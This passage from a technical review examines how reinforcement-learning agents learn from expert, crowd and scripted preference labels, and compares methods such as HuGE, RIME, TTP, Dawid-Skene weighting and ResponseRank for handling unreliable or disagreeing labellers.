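The expert crowd gave 69% more labels than the paid crowd. If the two agents really did equally well, this counts in the non-experts' favour, unless the extra labels were of little use, which may well be the case. In an earlier experiment with four rooms, a similar system learned about equally fast from 5, 20 or 100 labels per round. An agent that gains so little from more labels may not gain much from better ones either. The two individuals gave similar numbers of labels, but comparing one person with another can't show the effect of expertise.

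Experts also had little chance to use their knowledge in this task, because anyone who can read a floor plan can tell which position is closer to a goal. The main mistake to avoid is choosing a position just behind a wall, which is close in a straight line but far away on foot, and a degree in robotics doesn't help people avoid it.

### Labels that only guide exploration

GEAR builds on HuGE, a system that Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, designed to tolerate poor labels. HuGE works as follows:

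1. The researcher specifies a goal, such as a position in a room.
2. Labellers say which of two situations is closer to the goal. A Bradley-Terry model turns their answers into an estimated distance for every situation the agent has reached.
3. The software picks one of those situations, usually one with a short estimated distance. The agent returns to it and explores from there with random actions.
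4. The policy learns from the recordings by "hindsight relabelling". Wherever the agent ended up, the software treats that place as if it had been the goal, and the actions that led there as a correct example of how to reach it.

In step 4, training maximises

$$\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\ g = s_{t+h})$$

Here π is the policy, a_t is the action the agent took in situation s_t, and g is the goal, which the software replaces with the situation the agent actually reached h steps later. The formula contains no preference labels. If bad labels send the agent into the wrong room, it learns a correct route to the wrong room. That wastes time, but it doesn't train the agent to prefer the wrong room when someone asks for the right one. A reward model trained on the same labels would reward the agent for staying in the wrong room.

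Step 3 also allows for errors in the labels. The chance of picking a situation falls exponentially with its estimated distance from the goal. Suppose the labels make a dead end look one unit closer to the goal than a position on the correct route. With the default setting and only these two candidates, the software picks the dead end 73% of the time but still explores from the correct route the other 27%.

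Torne and colleagues tested this tolerance with a scripted labeller whose estimates of distance to the goal contained random errors. At a noise level of 1, if the errors on the two positions were independent, the script would wrongly order the centres of neighbouring rooms (about 0.5 units apart) 36% of the time, and the start and the goal (about 1.6 units apart) 13% of the time. The estimated distances then pointed to three places, only one of them the goal. The agent still learned to reach the goal, though more slowly. It also succeeded, again more slowly, when the script gave no label unless one position was clearly closer. For this kind of learner, losing the close pairs slows learning but does not reduce final performance.

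GEAR adds a check that the agent can reach the chosen position from its current one, because nobody moves it back between attempts. With GEAR, Balsells and colleagues trained two real robots, each starting with about ten demonstrations. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with 453 labels from 40 crowd workers, and a robot arm learned to push an object with 200 labels from 22 workers. The study had no expert group for comparison.

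Torne and colleagues also compared HuGE with an agent that trained on a reward model, using scripted labels for both. The table shows the average distance from the goal at the end of training, in units that differ between tasks. In the last column, the second agent's algorithm trained directly on the reward function that generated the labels.

| Task | Labels guide exploration (HuGE) | Labels train a reward model | No labels, original reward function |
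|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

In the four rooms and the maze, the reward model was clearly the problem, because the same algorithm succeeded with the original reward function. In block stacking, the algorithm failed even with that function, so the gap there is not evidence about the labels.

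In a further test, Torne and colleagues trained a simulated kitchen robot on 2,678 labels from 109 volunteers, whom they call non-experts, although 73% had a college or postgraduate degree. It performed better than when trained on 1,670 labels from four annotators or on scripted labels. The researchers take this as a sign that a wider variety of labellers doesn't harm training. But the volunteers gave 60% more labels than the four annotators, which may have helped, and the paper doesn't describe the four annotators' expertise.

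HuGE's tolerance of poor labels has two limits. Very poor labels make exploration almost undirected, so reaching the goal may take far too long in a large environment. More importantly, the method needs a goal that software can recognise without human help. Software can check a robot's position this way, but not whether walking is graceful or driving is considerate. For tasks like those, the labels have to define what counts as good, so their errors go into the reward.

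### Crowd labels in a reward model

Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on their crowd workers' labels, after filtering them for accuracy. They didn't train any agents on human experts' labels for comparison. Their two benchmarks were scripted labels and the hand-written reward itself. In simulated driving, these were the success rates over three runs:

| Task | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
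|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Straight road with aggressive traffic | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Crowd labels and the hand-written reward produced equal averages, but crowd labels led to much better results on the left turn and worse results on the other two tasks. On the ordinary straight road, the crowd-trained car succeeded less often and drove more slowly, at 12.6 metres per second compared with 13.7.

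The crowd-trained car may have done better on the left turn because the workers' first rule was to prefer a car that reached the finish, which is almost what the success rate measures. The hand-written reward combines reaching the finish with seven other terms. In one example, the car trained on that reward failed to brake and hit the vehicle ahead, while the crowd-trained car stopped and waited. Training on crowd labels can therefore work better than training on a "true" reward when the labelling rules fit the final test better than the reward does.

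Yuan and colleagues also trained simulated robots to walk, hop and run, using three standard algorithms for learning from fixed recordings. The table shows scores averaged over nine sets of recordings, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. "Simple" reward models score each moment separately, while "transformer" models also consider earlier moments.

| Algorithm | Hand-written reward | Script, simple | Crowd, simple | Script, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
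|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 82 | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3BC | 76 | 75 | 52 | 63 | 72 |

(Three of the nine scores behind TD3BC's 76 are identical to IQL's, including their standard deviations, so there may be a copying error.)

Agents trained with IQL and CQL did about as well on crowd labels as on scripted ones, but those trained with TD3BC and a simple reward model did much worse on crowd labels. On one set of walking recordings, for example, TD3BC with the simple model scored 26 with crowd labels and 86 with scripted ones. A transformer reward model raised the crowd-label score to 84, so the labels must have contained enough information to train a good walker, though a researcher who tried only one learner could easily have blamed the labellers. CQL showed a similar pattern in the smallest maze, where crowd labels scored 64 and scripted labels 94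 with the simple model, but 91 and 92 with the transformer.

The scoring also favours agents trained on scripted labels, because it uses the same hand-written reward that produced those labels. An agent that learned from the crowd to avoid abnormal walking might lose points on speed. The same bias applies to the study by Metcalf and colleagues, in which agents trained on scripted labels scored higher by the end of training.

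In five Atari games, with 2,000 labelled pairs each, agents trained on crowd labels scored higher on average than those trained on scripted labels:

| Game | True score | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78 | 62 | 65 |
| Breakout | 80 | 3 | 34 |
| Enduro | 197 | 190 | 192 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Q*bert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

With three runs each, only the difference in Breakout is convincing, and even there the crowd's agent scored less than half as much as the agent trained on the true score. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people captured details of play that a simple sum of rewards missed. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their rule for Breakout, which was to prefer the clip with more points. Ties may be a better explanation, since many short clips probably have the same number of points.

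Crowd labels gave worse results in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), which compared five ways of learning a reward model from a small number of well-chosen labels, usually 60 per task. With crowd workers' labels (probably those of Yuan and colleagues, whom the paper cites), none of the five methods predicted new labels well. Zhou and Biyik blame differences between the annotators' preferences, which a single reward model can't represent.

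However, careless mistakes could have had the same effect, and a reward model that predicts labels poorly could still train an excellent agent. If people choose the better clip 73% of the time, even a perfect reward model gets an average log-likelihood of −0.58 on their labels, not much better than the −0.69 of a coin flip. Zhou and Biyik measured only the predictions on these labels.

### When mistakes do harm

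The effect of mistakes depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. Suppose 1,000 labels cover ten kinds of pair, with 100 labels each, and 300 are wrong. If the mistakes are spread evenly, every kind of pair has 70 right labels and 30 wrong. The reward model then underestimates how much better one clip is than the other, but it still puts every pair in the right order. If the mistakes all fall on three kinds of pair, the reward model learns the wrong order for those three. This hardly matters when the clips in them are nearly equally good, but if they show a fallen robot starting to get up, the agent may learn to stay down.

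In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, agents often did badly when a random 10% of labels were wrong. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested whether mistakes that depend on the behaviour shown do more damage than random ones. They reversed 10% to 40% of a script's labels on three simulated robots, choosing which labels to reverse in several ways meant to imitate non-experts. They trained the agents with RIME, which tries to detect and correct wrong labels. The table shows final returns averaged over five runs, with 10% and then 30% of labels wrong.

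| Labels reversed | Two-legged walking | Running | Four-legged walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 848 / 363 | 652 / 473 | 575 / 313 |
| The two clips are most alike | 777 / 517 | 585 / 381 | 443 / 214 |
| The clips differ greatly in joint torque | 905 / 625 | 642 / 440 | 568 / 216 |
| The reward model gives the clips the closest scores | 918 / 498 | 550 / 182 | 460 / 195 |
| A mixture of similar clips and close scores | 762 / 369 | 562 / 295 | 326 / 156 |

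With 30% of labels wrong, the return in running was only 182 when the mistakes were on pairs with close predicted scores, compared with 473 when they were random. RIME looks for labels that contradict a confident prediction, so it has little chance of catching a wrong label when the reward model is unsure. Non-experts could plausibly make mistakes of this kind if pairs that are hard for the reward model are also hard for people.

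Li and colleagues suggest that mistakes on similar clips often do less harm because such clips have similar rewards. This fits the results for two-legged walking with 30% of labels wrong, but not those for the other two robots. It also fails in a simulated hammer task, where reversing the 10% of labels on the most similar clips gave a return of 1,378, compared with 4,058 for random mistakes. Similar clips can differ in a hidden detail, such as whether the hammer touches the nail.

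Agents trained on labels with patterned mistakes earned lower returns than agents trained on labels with random mistakes in 65 of 96 comparisons, which covered eight patterns, four error rates and three robots. Their returns were lower in 30 of 32 comparisons for running, 24 of 32 for four-legged walking and only 11 of 32 for two-legged walking. Going by the returns in the paper, they were also lower in 49 of 60 comparisons on three robot-arm tasks.

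These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. All the patterns for a given task and error rate share one baseline, so a few lucky runs with random mistakes would make every pattern look worse. Many of the differences are also small. In four-legged walking with 10% of labels wrong, random mistakes produced a return of 575 (standard deviation 270), and the paper counts a return of 568 as worse. For one mixture of torque and the reward model's uncertainty, the researchers tried several weightings and chose a separate one for each task and error rate, which may have exaggerated its effect.

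The choice of algorithm also affected performance. Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods that do not correct labels. RIME did not come first in 94% of the comparisons for running, 63% of those for two-legged walking and 56% of those for four-legged walking. A method called SURF often did worst, perhaps because it creates extra labels from its own reward model's predictions and so multiplies any mistakes.

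A program generated all of these mistakes, and the study doesn't show how often non-experts make them. Li and colleagues also examined natural mistakes by Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that process images and text. In a task about balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model gave the wrong label 46% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet the agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, so the agent could still learn from its labels which positions were clearly bad.

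Two larger models made far fewer mistakes (7% and 0.8%), but agents trained on their labels did worse than agents trained on labels with random mistakes at the same rates (−158 against −22, and −46 against −23). Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once, so these differences may be due to chance. In a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, the three models mislabelled 30% to 46% of the pairs. One mistake came from failing to detect that the ball was already in the goal. No agent learned this task, whether it was trained with the models' mistakes or random ones.

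## Can a learner weigh labels by reliability instead of discarding them?

Discarding is a crude way to allow for unreliable labellers, because it gives every label a weight of either one or zero. If labellers err independently and a researcher knows how accurate each of them is, the best way to combine their votes on a pair is to weight each vote by the log-odds of the labeller's accuracy p:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

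An expert who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to choose A when A is better as when B is better, so their vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 9. A vote for A from a non-expert who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by 2.33. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the expert's vote counts for 2.20 and each non-expert's for 0.85. The expert therefore outweighs two opposing non-experts (1.69 combined) but not three (2.54).

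The table shows how often a panel of one such expert and three such non-experts gets the right answer.

| Use of the labels | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The expert's label only | 90% |
| One vote each, with ties settled by a coin flip | 85% |
| Votes weighted by log-odds | 91% |

Counting all labels equally is worse here than discarding the non-experts' labels, and weighting labels by reliability is only slightly better than discarding them. Weighting helps more when there are more non-experts. With nine instead of three, the weighted vote is right 95% of the time.

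A labeller who guesses at random gets a weight of 0, and one who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so the second labeller's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Researchers rarely know how accurate their labellers are, but they can sometimes work it out from how often the labellers agree. Suppose that an expert agrees with each of two non-experts on 66% of pairs, and the non-experts agree with each other on 58%. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, then for any two labellers

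$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

The left side is 0.32 for the expert with either non-expert and 0.16 for the two non-experts. Accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% fit these numbers, but so do 10%, 30% and 30%, because the labellers would agree just as often if they all reversed their answers. To rule out the second solution, the researcher has to assume that most labellers do better than chance.

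Real data contain ties and gaps, and usually come from many more people. The standard tool for such data is an algorithm that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. Huang and colleagues use it on preference labels for language models, with "A", "B" and "tie" as the possible answers. It works like this:

1. Guess the right answer for each pair, for example by majority vote.
2. For each labeller, make a table of how often they gave each answer when the right answer was probably "A", "B" or "tie".
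3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each right answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that t is the right answer to pair i is proportional to

$$\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here π_t is the share of all pairs for which t is the right answer, y_ij is the answer that labeller j gave, and C is the entry in that labeller's table. If there are only two answers, both equally common, and errors are equally likely in both directions, this is the log-odds vote. The tables can also capture a labeller's habits. If someone often clicks "tie" on pairs that have a clear winner, the algorithm treats their ties as weak evidence without discounting their other answers.

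Huang and colleagues then give pairs more weight in training when reliable labellers agree on them. Under their formula, a pair on which such labellers split evenly counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. Their method still discards every pair whose most likely answer is a tie.

A single table per labeller assumes that the labeller is equally accurate on all pairs. If a project sends its hardest pairs to experts, they may look less accurate than non-experts who label the easy ones. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) addresses this by letting each labeller's accuracy vary with the item. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tables with a Bradley-Terry reliability parameter for each labeller and estimates it together with the rewards.

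Estimated reliabilities may be better for ranking labellers than for setting exact weights. *REALM* (2026) trains language models on labels from simulated annotators and learns a reliability value for each annotator. The learned values ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 settings. On tasks with more than two options, the estimates for reliable annotators with a true value of 0.9 were between 0.81 and 0.99, but on a two-option task the estimate for the reliable annotator was only 0.28. Most preference labels also have two options, and the log-odds formula requires each labeller's actual accuracy, not only the ranking.

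### When reliability depends on the pair

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers who each specialise in one kind of behaviour. A teacher's reliability is highest on pairs from their speciality and fades with distance from it:

$$\beta(A, B) = e^{-\lVert b\,([g(A),\,g(B)] - c)\rVert^2}$$

The function g summarises a clip in a few numbers, c marks the teacher's speciality, and b sets how quickly reliability fades. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign that a curve of this shape needs.) No teacher is reliable on a pair that combines clips from two specialities.

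The researchers trained agents with PEBBLE on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking on two legs. For each pair, they asked either a teacher chosen at random or the most reliable one. They also tried several ways of choosing pairs. The table gives final returns with standard deviations over five runs.

| Teacher | Choice of pairs | Pole on a cart | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
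| Most reliable | Reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the most reliable teacher clearly helped with walking. In the pole task, the difference of 360 has a standard error of about 210, so it could be due to chance. There are too few runs to distinguish between the three ways of choosing pairs.

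The researchers gave the learner each teacher's reliability, so it did not have to estimate this itself. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible with people, and that their first attempts to estimate reliability suggested it is hard. The experiment also tests choosing a teacher rather than weighting labels. Testing a learner that took labels from random teachers and weighted each label by its teacher's known reliability would have shown how much of the gain weighting alone could achieve.

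### Trusting, ignoring or flipping a labeller

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, developed a method called TTP that learns how far to trust each labeller while it learns the reward. It replaces the usual constant β in the Bradley-Terry model with a separate number α for each labeller k, which can be negative:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

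A labeller with α = −1 chooses the worse clip as often as one with α = 1 chooses the better. Training changes α in proportion to

$$\sum \left(y - P_k(A \succ B)\right)\left(R(A) - R(B)\right)$$

where y is 1 if the labeller chose A and 0 if they chose B. Suppose the reward model puts A ahead by 2 and the labeller's α is currently 0. Choosing A adds 1 to the sum and choosing B subtracts 1. Trust therefore rises for people who usually agree with the reward model and falls below zero for people who usually contradict it. For someone who clicks at random, the changes cancel out on average.

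Meanwhile, the reward model learns from the same labels, and each label's influence depends on its labeller's trust value, α. A negative α reverses the label. The method also rescales the trust values so that the largest is always 1, and further reduces the influence of labellers whose values are near zero.

Labellers don't need to judge the same pairs, because their labels all train one reward model. This is a practical advantage over Dawid and Skene's algorithm, since many robotics datasets have only one label per pair.

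Reversing every trust value and the whole reward function would fit the labels equally well, as with the three agreement rates, but the agent would then learn the opposite of what people wanted. Hosseini and colleagues address this by starting the reward model at zero and trusting everyone equally, so the first update is roughly an equal vote and the majority decides the direction. In simulations without an agent, three reliable labellers and one adversary, who tended to give the opposite answer, produced the right direction in all 200 runs, while one reliable labeller and three adversaries never did. With a large random starting reward, even the group with the reliable majority succeeded in only 36% of runs.

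The researchers then trained simulated robots with four scripted labellers, one of them an adversary. TTP succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. *RIME*'s method succeeded about half as often as TTP, and ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero. On the running task, TTP's return was about 800, and the best competing method's was 570.

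These results are weak evidence about non-experts, who probably rarely give the opposite of the right answer on purpose. The rival methods also don't use the labeller's identity, so they had no way to single out the adversary. TTP's lead was smaller with labellers who click at random, which is a more realistic test. An adversary can be more useful than a random labeller. With 500 labels on two-legged walking, a group of two reliable labellers, two random ones and an adversary produced a return of 533. Replacing the adversary with a third random labeller reduced it to 263, though the difference had disappeared by 3,000 labels.

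TTP gives each labeller only one trust value. A labeller who judges falls well but can't see wasted effort gets an average value, which is too low for pairs that differ in falls and too high for pairs that differ in wasted effort. Errors that depend on the behaviour shown, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, are therefore still a problem.

### Filtering and flipping single labels

*RIME* judges each label separately and ignores who gave it. For a label that names a winner, it looks at the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Labels below a lower threshold go into training unchanged, and those above an upper threshold go in reversed. The learner sets aside any in between. The upper threshold is 6.9, so the method reverses a label only when the model gave it a probability below 0.1%. The lower threshold is

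$$-\ln \rho + 0.5\rho + \beta_t s$$

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels the method trusted in the last update, and s is the spread of the losses. The multiplier β_t (which is unrelated to the reliability parameter) shrinks from 3 to 1 during training. The filter is therefore lenient while the reward model is still poor and becomes stricter later. Before any labels arrive, the method also trains the reward model to predict a bonus for exploring new situations, so that the model doesn't start from random guesses.

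The researchers tested the parts separately with 30% of a script's labels reversed. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Parts in use | Walking, return | Pressing a button, success |
|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 431 | 22% |
| Early training of the reward model | 483 | 26% |
| Early training and reversing | 492 | 35% |
| Early training and filtering | 693 | 51% |
| All three | 741 | 80% |

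Filtering, which is a form of discarding, made the largest difference on the walking task. Also reversing the most suspicious labels improved the average on both tasks, but results varied so much between runs that either gain could be due to chance. No part of the method fully makes up for bad labels. With 500 labels on the walking task, the return fell from 909 to 493 as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 30%. Doubling the number of labels raised it to 741.

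*RIME* also includes a test with real non-experts. Five students who knew nothing about robotics gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to backflip. The researchers told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the agent trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and did much better than one trained with PEBBLE. Some of these contradictions may reflect a different idea of a good backflip rather than mistakes. The test had no labels from human experts for comparison.

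*PrefMoE* tested a version of RIME's filter on a larger set of human labels. The labels for walking, running and hopping came from about 100 crowd workers in the project by Yuan and colleagues, and those for the robot-arm tasks from ten people. These are averages calculated from the paper's results:

| Task | Simple reward model | With RIME's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping, recordings of mixed quality | 43.6 | 53.3 |
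| The same, recordings that include expert behaviour | 77.8 | 81.3 |
| Five robot-arm tasks, success rate | 62.7% | 62.5% |

According to the paper's text, filtering lowered scores on most of the expert recordings, but the table shows two scores almost unchanged and a third ten points higher. Filtering did lower success on three of the five robot-arm tasks. The paper suggests that the filter removed informative pairs that were hard to judge. Discarding pairs that people disagree on carries the same risk.

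When the researchers reversed additional labels at random, the average score with the filter fell by only 2.5 points for every extra 10% reversed, compared with 6.8 for a more complex reward model without a filter. The filter helped less when they used the same number of pairs from 100 annotators instead of 10. The paper attributes this to real differences in people's criteria, which a filter for mistakes can't resolve.

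*PrefMoE* proposes combining four reward models, with weights that vary by clip. On the walking, running and hopping tasks, this method averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one reward model. The advantage was negligible with 10 annotators and large with 100. But because the weights depend on the clip and not on the labeller, the method still gives each clip a single score and can't represent two people who want different things from the same clip.

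Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, also ignore who gave each label. They limit how much the reward model can change as contradictory labels arrive, reasoning that an agent fails when its reward keeps shifting. Their method outperformed PEBBLE, but they used only scripted annotators.

### Choosing whom to ask

A learner that can estimate labelers' reliability can also use it to decide whom to ask. By the usual measure of information, one label from an expert who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits about which clip is better, and one from a non-expert who is right 70% of the time provides 0.12. Asking the expert is better, at least for the first label on a pair, if an expert label costs less than about 4.5 times as much as a non-expert label.

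However, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that asking a comparatively unreliable teacher is often more informative. This can happen under the Bradley-Terry model. When one clip is ahead by 3, a teacher with β = 3 almost never errs, so their labels show which clip is ahead but hardly anything about the size of the gap. A teacher with β = 1 errs about 5% of the time, and each of their labels carries about 40 times as much information about the gap's size. But when the gap is 0.3, the teacher with β = 3 is about 8 times as informative. The weaker teacher's advantage depends on knowing β, since otherwise the learner can't tell a small gap from a careless labeller.

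In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) also let the agent decide whether to ask for a comparison at all. It can act on what it already believes or pay a teacher for a comparison, and teachers differ in price and reliability. Planning several steps ahead worked better than collecting all the labels before acting. Planning which teacher to ask also worked better than leaving that choice out of the plan.

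Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose the question instead of the person. After each attempt at a task, their software picks the actions it is least sure about, and a crowd marks them "right" or "wrong". It estimates each person's accuracy C as the answers come in. If Δ is the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" ones, that person's answers multiply the weight of an action by

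$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta}$$

This is the log-odds vote again. Accuracies in the simulated crowd were 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, which give weights of 2.20, 1.39, 0.41 and −0.85. In one test, the software controlled insulin doses for three virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The table shows the share of training time that their blood glucose was in the healthy range.

| Patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
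|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and choosing the questions added another 5 to 8 percentage points. In a simple taxi game with many good routes, choosing the questions made almost no difference.

A separate test in a small version of Pac-Man compared agents that estimated the accuracy of their feedback with agents that assumed it was 80%. The agents that assumed 80% learned poorly when the true accuracy was 60% or lower, while those that estimated it did well throughout. When the true accuracy was 80%, however, assuming it worked better than estimating it. The agents in all these tests also received the ordinary reward, so mistaken feedback could do less damage than in training that relies on labels alone.

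### Learning from the strength of a preference

Disagreement can also indicate that a preference is weak. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses it this way and doesn't estimate anyone's reliability. The method uses signs of a strong preference, such as a quick answer or a unanimous vote, to sort comparisons from strongest to weakest, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. When a sign means different things for different people, as response time does for fast and slow readers, the method sorts each person's comparisons separately.

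Let s_j be the predicted lead of the preferred option in comparison j. The method adds a dummy comparison with a lead of 0 to the bottom of the list and maximises the probability of the whole order:

$$P = \prod_{j} \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i \ge j} e^{s_i}}$$

Suppose labellers were unanimous on one pair and split on another, and the reward model predicts leads of 2 and 0.5 respectively. The formula gives this order a probability of 46%. If the two predictions were swapped, the probability would be 14%. The loss therefore pushes the unanimous pair's lead above the split pair's. With one comparison in the list, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

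Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signs of preference strength on MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowd workers compared each pair of answers. They measured the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, and averaged over 30 runs. Using agreement among the four labellers as the sign of strength raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using labellers' own statements about whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time did not help, perhaps because labellers were also answering other questions while being timed.

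The 30% saving applies to projects that already have several labels per pair. A project with one label per pair would have to pay for three more per pair to measure agreement the same way, and might do better to label new pairs. The method also discards ties, although Kaufmann and colleagues note that ties could indicate a very weak preference.

In four simulated control tasks, the method generally improved both the reward model and the agent, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The strength of each preference in these tasks came from the true reward, which is a much cleaner signal than human agreement. Human labelers also split their votes when the difference between two options is large but hidden from them, and the method would wrongly treat that preference as weak.

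### Tests on real people

Few of these methods have faced labels from both experts and non-experts:

| Method | Who gave the labels |
|---|---|
| Daniels-Koch and Freedman | Four scripted teachers |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Scripted labellers |
| Xue and colleagues | Scripted labellers |
| Erskine and colleagues | Four simulated trainers |
| *REALM* | Simulated annotators |
| *RIME* | Scripts, and five students with no knowledge of robotics |
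| *PrefMoE* | About 100 crowd workers on some tasks, ten annotators on others |
| Huang and colleagues | Experts and crowd workers (MultiPref) |
| *ResponseRank* | Experts and crowd workers (MultiPref), and simulations |

The last two methods train on labels from both groups but don't use who was an expert. Both tests on MultiPref concern written answers. None of the studies in the table compared real experts with real non-experts on robots or games.

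### Shared errors and different values

Every method that infers reliability from the labels themselves can mistake a shared error for the truth. If the two non-experts in the earlier example had the same accuracies as before but made identical mistakes, they would agree with each other on every pair, and the expert would still agree with each of them on 66%. The formula for agreement would then give the non-experts an accuracy of 100% and the expert 66%. A learner that used these estimates would ignore the expert, who is the only one of the three able to correct the shared mistakes.

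A difference in values on 34% of pairs would produce the same agreement rates, so the expert would look just as unreliable. Filtering individual labels has the same problem, because the reward model used to judge each label was trained on the other labels. *ResponseRank* has a related weakness, since two groups with strong but opposite preferences look like one group with weak preferences.

Weighting can reduce a minority's influence almost as much as discarding its labels. In the earlier example of ten careful labellers, three preferred a fast robot and agreed with the cautious majority on 60% of pairs. If a learner treats the majority's view as correct, it gives each of the three a weight of 0.41, and together they count for less than one labeller with an estimated accuracy of 80%. If they had disagreed on most pairs, TTP might have reversed their labels. Hosseini and colleagues warn that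 their method could override valid preferences in this way, and Freedman and colleagues restrict theirs to teachers who share the same values.

For a factual question, such as which car came closer to a pedestrian, a researcher can guard against shared errors by including pairs with known answers. If a labeller is right 70% of the time, fifty such pairs are enough to estimate that accuracy to within about 13 percentage points. Questions of taste have no known answers, so the designer has to decide whose preferences count before calculating any weights.
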